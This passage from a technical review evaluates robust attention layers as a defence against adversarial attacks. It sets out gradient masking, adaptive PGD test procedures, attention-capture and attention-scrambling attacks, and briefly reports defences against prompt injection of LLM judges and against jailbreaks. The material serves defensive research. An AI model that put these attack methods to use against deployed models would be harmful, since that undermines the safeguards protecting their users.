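Other recent work applies robust aggregation across attention heads or across whole models. To stop models from describing objects that are not in the image, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (2026) takes the median of the attention scores across heads, so that one erratic head cannot distort the estimate of where the model should attend. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* takes a majority vote among several models acting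 as judges. A committee of seven reduced the success rate of injected instructions to 19.3%, from 73.8% for Gemma-3-4B alone. This result shows robust aggregation working against a real attack on a newer model, but the defence requires running seven models. The same thesis discusses limiting attention weights within a model and notes that this approach still lacks rigorous guarantees.

Several other attention designs have been tested in language models on Wikipedia text with random words replaced. *Transformer Meets Twicing* (2025) and *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting* (2025) found lower perplexity than with standard attention, while *QUEST* found almost no difference. None of these designs replaces the average with an M-estimator.

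To defend against jailbreaks, *AttentionSwitch* (2026) keeps the ordinary average and learns to scale the output of selected heads up or down. By default it adjusts 20% of the heads, by an amount that depends on each head's query, without changing the output's direction. It outperformed existing defences when training data were scarce. Unlike a robust layer, it needs training data, but it leaves most heads unchanged, whereas Huber's loss at δ = 0.1 changes nearly all of them.

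## Testing with attacks that target the defence

The Vicuna results show why a defence needs testing with adaptive attacks, but such attacks are easy to get wrong. An attack such as PGD follows the gradient of the model's error, the list of derivatives showing how the error changes with each pixel. Gradient masking occurs when a layer makes these derivatives zero, erratic or misleading, so that PGD fails even though altered images that fool the model still exist.

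*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three ways a defence can spoil gradients, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same classification. Gradients can be missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, they can be random because the defence is random, or they can vanish or explode along a long chain of computation. Robust attention is not random, but its clipped factors, divisions by small numbers and long chain of rounds could cause the other two problems.

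### Attacking through the iterations

A token's value vector affects the layer's output directly, as a term in each weighted average, and indirectly, through its distance from the estimate, which determines the token's factor in every round. An attacker who treats the factors as constants captures only the direct effect. In the earlier example, three clean tokens lie around 5.0 and a corrupted token with a weight of 0.1 lies at 14. Under Huber's loss with δ = 1, constant factors give a derivative of 0.012 for the corrupted value, which implies that pushing the token further out would raise the output. The true derivative is zero, because the output stays at 5.11 however far out the token goes. The attack therefore has to differentiate through all K rounds, including the factors.

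A gradient attack can fail even when the gradient is correct. Huber-MCP with γ = 4 gives the token at 14 a factor of exactly zero. After two rounds the output is 5.00, and its derivatives with respect to that token's value and attention weight are both zero, so a gradient attack would leave the token where it is. Moving it to 6.11 would raise the output to 5.11, the largest shift available, and simple trial and error would find that position.

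Division causes the opposite problem. The ℓ1 and MCP factors contain 1/r, whose derivative is −1/r². At a distance of 0.01, the ℓ1 factor is 100 and its derivative is −10,000. Rescaling the weights cancels much of this growth in exact arithmetic, but in a common 16-bit number format the squared term overflows once the distance falls below about 0.004. Athalye and colleagues found a similar fault in a defence that randomly switches off neurons, whose gradients exploded because the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. After they fixed this and averaged over the randomness, their attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8/255.

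With K = 8 rounds per layer, a twelve-layer image model reweights its value vectors 96 times in sequence, and the gradient has to pass back through all 96 steps.

### Defences that passed weaker tests

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences presented at a 2018 machine learning conference as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

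One of the seven, PixelDefend, runs a long procedure to clean each image before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole procedure, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, and they reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using gradients from a simple approximation of the procedure, and accuracy fell to 9%.

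By 2020 most designers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless bypassed all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only well-known tools. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

Of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all is the most like MCP. It keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input switches different outputs on and off, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to nearby images. MCP also switches tokens on and off, but less abruptly, because its factor falls to zero continuously. Hou and colleagues designed ProAttention to limit outliers, but its clipping and division could unintentionally hide gradients.

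### A test procedure

1. Fix the loss, the thresholds and K before attacking, and use the same setting for every column of the results. State the budget and what the attacker knows.
2. Differentiate through every round. On a few inputs, compare the computed gradient with the measured effect of a small change to one pixel, and count the entries that are zero or not finite.
3. Run PGD from several random starting points until further steps stop lowering accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.
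4. Make each step much smaller than the budget, for instance a quarter of it or less, and try at least two step sizes.
5. Change the objective as well, for example by steering each image towards every wrong class in turn.
6. Attack without the defended model's gradients. Use methods that need only its scores or final answers, random sampling within the budget, and images made for the plain model or for a version with Huber's loss.
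7. Repeat PGD with gradients from a smoothed version of the layer.
8. Count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.
9. Check that more steps and larger budgets do more damage.

Most of this advice comes from Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues. The gradient check and the Huber version are additions for robust attention. Ready-made attacks cover part of the list. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) tests a different attention design with PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Tramèr and colleagues warn that no automatic attack can replace one tailored to the defence.

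The smoothed version uses what Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real layer to get the model's answer and uses the smooth layer only to compute the gradient. For Huber-MCP, one candidate is the factor 1/(1 + (r/δ)²), which never reaches zero and whose influence also peaks at δ. For the token at 14 in the example, it gives a derivative of about −0.0014. The minus sign means that moving the token inwards would raise the output, which can't be seen from the real layer's gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative under this kind of budget, so even a tiny value can help, unless the effects of other tokens outweigh it. Nobody appears to have tried this factor on a trained model. An attack that uses the approximation also needs more steps than an ordinary one, because each step is slightly wrong.

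Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients do more damage than attacks with full access.
- Even an unlimited budget does not bring the attack's success rate to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

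Many researchers came to treat this list as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from bad gradients.

A robust layer makes each attack step slower, but the extra computing time should not count as protection either, because a patient attacker ends up with the same adversarial image.

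A weak attack also makes adversarial training less effective when it supplies the training examples. One of the nine defences from 2018, which recodes pixel values as strings of zeros and ones, reached 80% accuracy after such training. A better attack cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of a model with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many later combinations, so tests of a robust layer combined with adversarial training on images should include a comparison with adversarial training alone.

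### One step against seven on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results for ViT show the first of the five warning signs. Hou and colleagues used the same seven-step PGD attack as on ImageNet, which should reduce accuracy more than single-step FGSM. The table gives accuracy for MCP with γ = 4.

| Model | PGD, 1/255 | FGSM, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 34.61 | 60.43 | 0.26 | 35.05 |
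| K = 1 | 26.16 | 52.82 | 1.03 | 35.22 |
| K = 2 | 39.04 | 55.49 | 2.22 | 39.84 |
| K = 3 | 65.15 | 67.03 | 6.47 | 47.38 |
| K = 4 | 74.72 | 72.71 | 14.64 | 49.26 |
| K = 5 | 76.75 | 74.35 | 23.34 | 49.42 |
| K = 6 | 77.39 | 76.01 | 28.94 | 48.23 |

At a budget of 1/255, the order reverses from K = 4 onwards, and the model is 1.4 to 2.4 points more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. If the tests used all 10,000 images, chance is unlikely to explain three differences in the same direction.

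The step size is a likely cause. As on ImageNet, each step of 2/255 spans the whole permitted range at this budget, so after each step nearly every pixel is at one end of its range, as in FGSM. If PGD started from the original image, its first step would produce the FGSM image, and the other six steps must have weakened the attack slightly overall. In that case, keeping the most damaging image found would have made PGD at least as strong as FGSM.

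But coarse steps can't be the whole explanation, because plain ViT faced the same steps and PGD still lowered its accuracy 26 points further than FGSM did. PGD's lead is just as large at K = 1, but it shrinks to 16 points at K = 2 and 2 points at K = 3, then disappears. The extra rounds evidently make the coarse attack less effective. They may make the model's error change so sharply between neighbouring images that large steps overshoot, or spoil the gradients in the ways described above. The model may also have become more robust, leaving only images that need a finer search.

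The reversal therefore suggests a weak attack or gradient masking, but does not prove either. PGD still does far more damage than FGSM at 8/255, where each step is a quarter of the budget, so the gradients cannot be entirely useless. Even at that budget, PGD's lead over FGSM falls from 41 points at K = 3 to 19 at K = 6.

Whatever the cause, the published robust accuracy of 77.39% at 1/255, from K = 6, is too high, because FGSM alone lowers the same model's accuracy to 76.01%. If the two attacks fool the model on different images, the share it classifies correctly under both could be as low as about 61%.

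A rerun at K = 6 with 100 steps of 0.25/255 and ten random starting points would help to distinguish between the explanations. If accuracy fell below the FGSM figure but stayed far above that of plain ViT, coarse steps would be the likely explanation and much of the robustness would probably be real. If FGSM still lowered accuracy more than the rerun, or if a gradient-free attack or one using a smoothed version of the layer lowered it much further, gradient masking would be the better explanation.

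The results at 8/255 need the same rerun because the attack used only seven steps. One adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same perturbation budget under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, while Pro-ViT's best figure is 33.40% under a weaker attack. The networks differ, and Pro-ViT needed no training, but this comparison gives no reason to prefer Pro-ViT where adversarial training is feasible.

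### Adaptive attacks on graph networks

Researchers have tested robust averaging more thoroughly in graph networks. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues examined published graph defences in 2022 and, according to Hou and colleagues' graph-network paper, found that most were much less robust than their designers had claimed. Under adaptive attacks, the defences' performance easily fell below that of a simple network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores the links.

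Hou and colleagues used the same kind of attack. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker first lets every possible link take any value between 0 and 1 to make gradients available. PGD then adjusts these values to increase the defended network's error. Finally, the attacker treats the values as probabilities, samples many graphs in which each link is again either present or absent, and keeps the most damaging one.

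In the local version of the attack, the attacker targets one node at a time, with a budget given as a percentage of the node's original number of links. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Undefended (GCN) | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
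| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| RUNG with ℓ1 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG with MCP | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

SoftMedian and TWIRLS are much more robust than the undefended network at moderate budgets, but both do worse than the graph-free network once the attacker can change half as many links as the attacked node has. A third defence, ElasticGNN, behaved like them in a preliminary test. Hou and colleagues, who propose the network RUNG, did not know how to attack ElasticGNN adaptively, so they tested it with attacks transferred from other models.

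### How the ℓ1 bias builds up

SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN are the three defences that share the ℓ1 loss, but they apply it differently. SoftMedian finds the median of a node's neighbours, coordinate by coordinate, and gives each neighbour a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from that median. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN adjust all the node vectors f_i together to minimise an objective that, in its basic form, is

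Σ ρ(‖f_i/√d_i − f_j/√d_j‖) + λ Σ ‖f_i − f_i⁰‖²

The first sum runs over the links and pulls linked nodes together, where d_i is the number of links at node i. The second sum keeps each node near its starting vector f_i⁰. TWIRLS uses ρ(r) = r and solves the problem by IRLS. ElasticGNN adds a squared term for the links and uses a different solver.

With ρ(r) = r, every false link pulls equally hard. If we ignore the clean neighbours and the scaling by √d_i, m false links all pulling in the same direction shift the node's vector by m/(2λ). Hou and colleagues measured how far the vectors moved between the clean and the attacked graph, and the shift under ℓ1 did grow with the budget.

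### Replacing ℓ1 with MCP

RUNG keeps the same objective but uses MCP for ρ, so a link between nodes that differ by more than γ has no effect. Under attack, its vectors hardly moved from their clean values. The two RUNG rows in the table differ only in the loss, so they are the most direct comparison available between MCP and ℓ1. At the largest attack budget, accuracy is 69.3% with MCP and 14.0% with ℓ1.

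Even so, RUNG is no better than the graph-free network at budgets of 50% and above. The figures are consistent with about 150 attacked nodes, so the 3.3-point gap at the largest budget could be chance. Under heavy attack, MCP keeps the damage from false links small, but the true links no longer give a measurable benefit.

RUNG's accuracy also barely changes between budgets of 100% and 200%. This is one of the five warning signs, but it has a harmless explanation here. A model that discards false links can fall back on each node's own features, which the attacker does not change. Another check is reassuring, because the attacks that Hou and colleagues transferred to RUNG from every other model all did less damage than the adaptive attack. The adaptive attacker also switched to mostly adding links between nodes with similar features, which MCP does not discard, so the gradients must have carried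 some useful information. But a link that MCP discards has no gradient, so an attack with smoothed factors would still be worth running.

Hou and colleagues also ran a global attack, which is designed to reduce accuracy over all test nodes. The next table compares the adaptive version with a transfer attack made on an undefended network. In both cases, the attacker can change 40% of the links in Cora-ML.

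| Model | Clean | Transfer | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Undefended (GCN) | 85.0 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| SoftMedian | 85.0 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| RUNG with ℓ1 | 85.8 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| RUNG with MCP | 84.6 | 77.9 | 65.1 |

Under the transfer attack, GNNGuard is 20 points more accurate than the undefended network, but under the adaptive attack the difference is less than 3 points. RUNG's accuracy is 12.8 points higher under the transfer attack than under the adaptive one. Under the adaptive attack, RUNG is still more accurate than every other graph network, but it only matches the graph-free model. Hou and colleagues kept γ at 3 for all budgets, so RUNG's figures all use the same setting, unlike those in the CIFAR-10 row.

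MCP did better than ℓ1 in other tests too. When the attacker added 100 new nodes to the citation network Citeseer, accuracy was 51.1% with MCP and 39.2% with ℓ1. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger network, accuracy after an attack on 10% of the links was 61.2% with MCP and 49.6% with ℓ1. Adversarial training raised RUNG's accuracy on Cora-ML at the 40% budget from 65.1% to 69.1%, which is higher than the graph-free network's accuracy.

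The defence's robustness also depends on the design of the surrounding network. RUNG applies its learned matrices first and then averages over neighbours ten times with no learned step in between. When Hou and colleagues put the same MCP factors into a GCN, which has a learned matrix in every layer, accuracy at the 40% budget was only 56.5%. They attribute this to the matrices changing the distances between nodes, so that a false link that stands out in one layer may look normal in the next. Transformers also have learned matrices between their attention layers, so RUNG's results may overstate how well the defence would work in them.

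### Graph attention

The graph attention network (GAT) is closer to a transformer, since it computes an attention weight for each neighbour before averaging. In the ProTransformer paper, Hou and colleagues used the same type of adaptive PGD to attack the version with MCP.

| Cora-ML | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| GAT with MCP | 84.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |

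The gain from MCP grows with the attack budget, from 4.3 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 40%, as expected if MCP stops the bias from building up. The mixed settings in the MCP row make little difference. MCP helps here even though a standard GAT has learned matrices in every layer, so such matrices do not always weaken MCP as much as they did in the GCN.

The ProTransformer tables leave out the graph-free network. The graph-network paper includes it and reports identical figures for the plain GAT on the same data, so its graph-free results are a fair comparison. On Cora-ML, the GAT with MCP beats the graph-free network's 65.0% at every budget, though by only 1.5 points at the largest. On Citeseer, MCP raises the GAT's accuracy at the 40% budget from 41.2% to 57.7%, but the graph-free network scores 67.7%. The defended GAT is already behind it when the attacker can change 10% of the links.

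## Attacks and inputs that the estimator cannot handle

Some weaknesses of robust attention would remain even with ideal thresholds and exact convergence, because they follow from the design. The layer takes the attention weights as given and uses distance as its only sign of corruption. It also leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so a perturbation can bypass it. The worked examples are calculated from the formulas, and nobody appears to have checked them on a trained model.

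### Captured attention weights

Suppose a corrupted token at 14 holds some share of the attention weight and three clean tokens at 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8 split the rest equally. With δ = 1 and γ = 4, the exact estimates are:

| Corrupted weight | Average | ℓ1 | Huber | MCP | Huber-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.90 | 5.00 | 5.11 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 8.60 | 5.20 | 5.67 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 10.40 | 14.00 | 13.33 | 14.00 | 14.00 |

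When the corrupted token has a weight of 0.6, every robust estimate is worse than the ordinary average, because the clean tokens are now the outliers. The ℓ1 estimate equals the corrupted value. Under Huber's loss, the clean tokens exert a combined pull of at most 0.4δ, so the estimate stays within 0.4δ/0.6, or about 0.67δ, of the corrupted value. Stopping after three rounds leaves the Huber estimate at 12.5, which is still worse than ordinary attention.

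An attacker has to raise a token's score to increase its attention weight. In an image model with 197 tokens whose scores are otherwise equal, one token gets more than half of the weight once its score exceeds the others by more than ln 196, or about 5.3.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) replaced one square of 16 × 16 pixels, 0.5% of the image, with a pattern optimised so that its key would match as many queries as possible. The strongest version of the attack reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B from 85.0% to 0.1%, while a pattern optimised only to raise the model's output error reduced it to 3.1%. The difference was larger for the object detector DETR-R101. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under the output attack and to 2.1 when the attacker also targeted the attention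 scores.

The attack works best when the queries form a cluster at a distance from the keys, because moving a single key towards the cluster then makes it the best match for nearly every query. Large learned matrices also help the attacker by magnifying small changes. In ViT-B's first layer, the largest magnification by the combined query and key matrices rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

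Ordinary gradient attacks mostly miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Random search was not an adequate substitute, leaving ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy. The FGSM and PGD attacks that Hou and colleagues ran on ViT follow the output error, so they probably tested this weakness very little. A proper test of a robust layer should include an attack that raises the attention scores directly.

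Attention capture also occurs in models that process text. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) derives bounds under which a fixed set of tokens holds most of the weight whatever the other tokens are. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), an optimised image dominated attention in every head of a vision-language model and kept its effect when the user asked a different question.

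### Scrambled attention weights

An attacker can also corrupt the attention weights without concentrating them on one token. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack that moves weight away from the tokens that mattered on the clean image. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ignored the output error. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and optimised the change only to push an object detector's attention scores towards a chosen pattern.

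| Target pattern for the scores | Mean average precision, DETR-R50 |
|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 42.1 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 |
| All scores equal | 0.97 |
| Order of the scores reversed | 1.28 |
| Peak moved to the least relevant token | 2.48 |
| Scores shuffled | 2.58 |

A robust average offers little protection here because the damage is in the weights. If all the scores are equal, every token gets the same weight, and the estimate settles wherever most of the value vectors lie. In a photograph with one small object, that is probably the background. MCP could then discard the object's tokens as outliers, whereas an ordinary average would still include a small contribution from them. Jayasundara and colleagues leave defences to future work.

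*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that sufficiently small perturbations leave the attention weights of a simplified vision transformer close to their clean values. But the detector results show that a perturbation of 8/255 is too large for this to hold in a full-sized model.

### Limiting the scores

The Lipschitz constant of a calculation is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For softmax this constant is one half, according to *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025). An attacker must therefore change some score by at least 1 to raise a weight from 0.1 to 0.6. The scores are more vulnerable because they are dot products. The effect of a small change in a key grows with the length of the query, and dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

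*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews two replacements for dot-product attention. L2 attention scores each pair by the negative squared distance between query and key. Its Lipschitz bound depends on the number of tokens but no longer on the magnitude of the input. LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer, uses scaled cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the query and key.

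Cosine similarity gives a simple guarantee against capture. If a scale τ keeps every score between −τ and τ, the largest weight that one token among N can have is

1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−2τ))

With 197 tokens, a single token can receive at most 22% of the attention weight at τ = 2, and less than half for any τ below about 2.6. Several corrupted tokens together can still receive most of the weight. The limit also applies to uncorrupted tokens, so a head could no longer concentrate on the single patch that matters. Normalising only the keys, as *QUEST* does, gives a weaker guarantee because the scores still depend on the length of the query.

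Other evidence also favours attention that stays spread out. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proves that the more a layer can concentrate its attention weights, the further an attack can move them. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that a vision transformer was less vulnerable on medical images for which its last layer spread attention over more tokens. But spreading attention too far would do the same damage as the attack that made all the scores equal.

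Any redesign of the attention scores needs its own adversarial tests. Differential attention subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant context, but Takahashi and colleagues show that the subtraction adds the maps' sensitivities when an input change moves them in opposite directions. If the maps are equally sensitive and the subtraction factor is the usual 0.8, the result is 1.8 times as sensitive as either map. In their experiments, attacks on differential attention generally succeeded at least as often as attacks on standard attention, and the gap was widest on datasets with few classes.

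### Small changes to every token

A pixel attack changes every patch a little, so it leaves no clean majority for the estimator to rely on. If the attack adds the same vector u to every value vector, neither the distances between them nor the factors change, and the estimate moves by exactly u under all five losses, as the ordinary average does.

Losses that give distant points less influence can magnify small changes. For example, if two tokens lie on a line, one at 0 with a weight of 0.6 and the other at 3.2 with a weight of 0.4, Huber-MCP with δ = 1 and γ = 4 gives an estimate of 0.23. If an attacker moves the first token up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.16. The narrower gap between the tokens gives the second one more influence. The ordinary average rises by only 0.02, and no combination of 0.1 changes could move it by more than 0.1.

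Acharya and colleagues confirmed in a control experiment with Gaussian errors that robust estimators also have no advantage when the small errors are harmless noise. The average does not defend against adversarial changes either, because these changes are not random, as the gap between 39.9 and 0.97 in the detector experiment shows.

One defence suited to this threat is to enforce a low Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the network can amplify any small change to its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares two simple non-transformer networks on CIFAR-10. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as the attack budget grew. Adversarial training is the other obvious defence.

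### Corrupted tokens at ordinary distances

If a corrupted token lies as far from the estimate as the clean tokens do, all the factors are equal and cancel in the rescaling. The layer then returns the ordinary average, whichever loss it uses. An attacker who knows this can look for a substitute word whose value vector lies in a harmful direction from the estimate, but about as far away as those of the clean tokens.

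Placing a token just inside the cut-off γ is a poor strategy for an attacker, who does better by moving it further in. With γ = 4, a token at a distance of 3.9 escapes the cut-off, but its factor is only 3.5% as large as that of a token at 2.3, a typical clean distance in BERT. Typical perturbed tokens in BERT were already well within this cut-off, although the attack was not designed to keep them there.

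With ℓ1 and MCP, a token can be most harmful when it is unusually close to the centre. Suppose many clean tokens hold 90% of the weight and lie 2.3 from their common centre, spread evenly in all directions. A corrupted token with the other 10% lies 0.6 from the centre. The output of ordinary attention moves by 0.06. The exact MCP estimate with γ = 4 moves the full 0.6, onto the corrupted token, because the pulls of the clean tokens largely cancel. Three rounds of reweighting cover 0.44 of that distance. Huber's loss with δ = 1 limits the shift to 0.12.

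A shift of 0.44 is small compared with the distance of 2.3 between clean tokens and their centre. Whether it could change a prediction depends on how the later layers process it. But the example shows that an adaptive attack on MCP should search near the estimate as well as far from it.

Lowering the threshold does not help when clean and corrupted tokens are equally far from the estimate. Detecting the corruption then requires another method, such as adversarial training.

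### Outliers that carry information

A robust layer downweights outlying value vectors without distinguishing useful tokens from corrupted ones. For example, in a head that detects negations or names, the relevant token can differ sharply from the tokens around it, and the layer then downweights it.

Trained transformers also produce outliers without an attack. Many heads put most of their attention weight on a sink token, such as the first token of the text, when they have little to contribute. Some vision transformers include extra tokens with no image content, called register tokens, which can play a similar role.

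In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) compared the mean and the geometric median of the internal activations of 19 models. The two agreed closely in 15 models. In the other four (two DINOv3 vision models and two ModernBERT language models), a few tokens with extreme values made the mean between 1.7 and 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of those four, the mean also pointed in a very different direction. Simon and colleagues link such tokens to sinks and registers.

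This is only indirect evidence about robust attention, because Simon and colleagues measured the vectors that pass between layers, pooled over many tokens, rather than the value vectors within a head. Sink tokens can have large activations but small value vectors. The measurement does show that replacing a mean with a geometric median can make a large difference in some models even without an attack.

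A robust estimator could discard information that ordinary attention keeps. Suppose a sink token has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0, and an informative token has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 10. Ordinary attention outputs 3. With the ℓ1 loss, the exact output is 0 because the sink has more than half of the weight, so the informative token's value has no effect. MCP with γ = 4 also gives 0, while Huber's loss with δ = 1 gives 0.43. A model trained with ordinary attention would have parameters fitted to an output of 3.

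This mechanism might explain part of LLaMA's loss of clean accuracy under ℓ1 and MCP, but direct evidence is lacking. An engineer could look for evidence by measuring how often one token holds more than half of a head's attention weight, and how much the output of those heads changes when the robust layer replaces the original.

One possible fix is to leave the sink out of the robust step. The layer would keep the sink's share of the output unchanged, apply the robust estimator to the remaining tokens, and add the two parts in their original proportions. In the example, this restores the output of 3. This should be safe if the sink is a fixed marker at the start of the text, because the first token in a text generator attends only to itself, so later text cannot alter its value vector. Exempting any token with a large weight would not be safe, because an attacker could give a large weight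 to a token they control.

### Error that grows with dimension

Simple robust estimators become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, and value vectors have many dimensions. Acharya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the geometric median and a lower bound on the error of any estimator. For N observations in d dimensions with noise of size σ, both bounds contain a term proportional to σ√(d/N), which shrinks as N grows. Both also contain a contamination term that does not shrink as N grows, and it is √d times larger in the bound for the geometric median.

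In their application, d is 4 or 5, so the gap is a factor of about 2. A BERT attention head has 64 dimensions, so the gap there is a factor of 8. Acharya and colleagues note that another estimator, the half-space median, would close the gap but is impractical to compute in more than a few dimensions.

An upper bound alone does not show that the error really grows, but a simple case does. Suppose each component of the clean vectors has independent noise of size σ. In 64 dimensions, the clean vectors lie about 8σ from their centre, mostly at right angles to any direction the attacker chooses. If the estimate moves a distance s in that direction, each clean token pulls it back with a strength of only about s/8σ, while each distant corrupted token pulls with full strength. The two sides balance when

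s ≈ 8σ × ε/(1 − ε)

where ε is the corrupted share of the weight. At ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.89σ. On a line, the median would move by only 0.14σ.

Huber's loss has the same problem. When δ exceeds the clean distances, corrupted tokens can shift the estimate by at most εδ/(1 − ε), but δ must then grow with √d because those distances do. MCP ignores tokens farther away than γ, but a corrupted token at the ordinary distance of 8σ can still cause about the same shift.

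The shift stays near 11% of the typical distance between tokens, regardless of the number of dimensions. It matters if a later layer uses the direction the attacker chose, because clean tokens vary by only σ in that direction.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In one layer of Evo1, a model of genomes, Simon and colleagues found that 4 of 4,096 principal directions contained 99% of the variation. If value vectors are similarly concentrated, their effective dimension is lower and the shift is smaller relative to the variation in the main directions. The same shift would stand out more in the remaining directions, where clean tokens hardly vary.

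### Routes around the attention layer

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens. The residual connections and the feed-forward layers that follow attention process each token separately, so they cannot carry a perturbation from an altered word to its neighbours. But they keep the altered word's own vector altered, and every later attention layer receives it again.

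How much this matters depends on which token vectors the model uses to produce its output. BERT classifies a text from a special token that the attacker does not edit, so the perturbation must pass through attention at least once. An object detector uses the vectors of many image tokens, and a pixel attack changes all of them. If a chatbot predicts its next word from a token that the attacker wrote, the residual connections carry that token's vector directly to the output.

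The descent theorem of Hou and colleagues covers only the loss inside one layer, so it does not guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same.

A guarantee for the whole model needs a bound on how much a change to the input can alter the output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn such a bound into a certificate. If the Lipschitz constant is L and the top class leads the next by a margin M, no change smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the prediction. A large margin therefore does not guarantee robustness if L is also large. In the paper's example of one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of 0.07, while a network with L = 1 was certified to a distance of 0.24.

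L is hard to control in transformers. A residual connection adds a step's output to its input, so a change in the input can double even if the step itself never magnifies it. A twelve-layer model has 24 such steps, one attention and one feed-forward step per layer, so the worst-case bound is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. Ordinary attention is worse because it has no finite bound.

Newhouse and colleagues tried to train transformers with bounds on their sensitivity that hold throughout training. With 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, their model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they loosened the constraints enough to match the 39.4%, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything. The true sensitivity is probably far lower. On a large batch of text, that model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480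 for the unconstrained model.

Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer's robustness at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. Putting a robust estimator into each layer would not provide the bound needed for certification, because the attention scores would still be unbounded and MCP can magnify small changes.

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for any classifier, including one with robust attention. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. The certified distance grows with the noise level and the size of the majority. The guarantee is probabilistic and requires many runs of the model, and robust layers make each run slower. Because the guarantee comes entirely from the noise and the vote, robust attention would help only if it made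 the votes more consistent.

According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the available certificates for models that generate text from images and instructions apply most naturally to single components, such as the image encoder. It remains difficult to certify the whole process, from combining image and text to following instructions and writing the reply.
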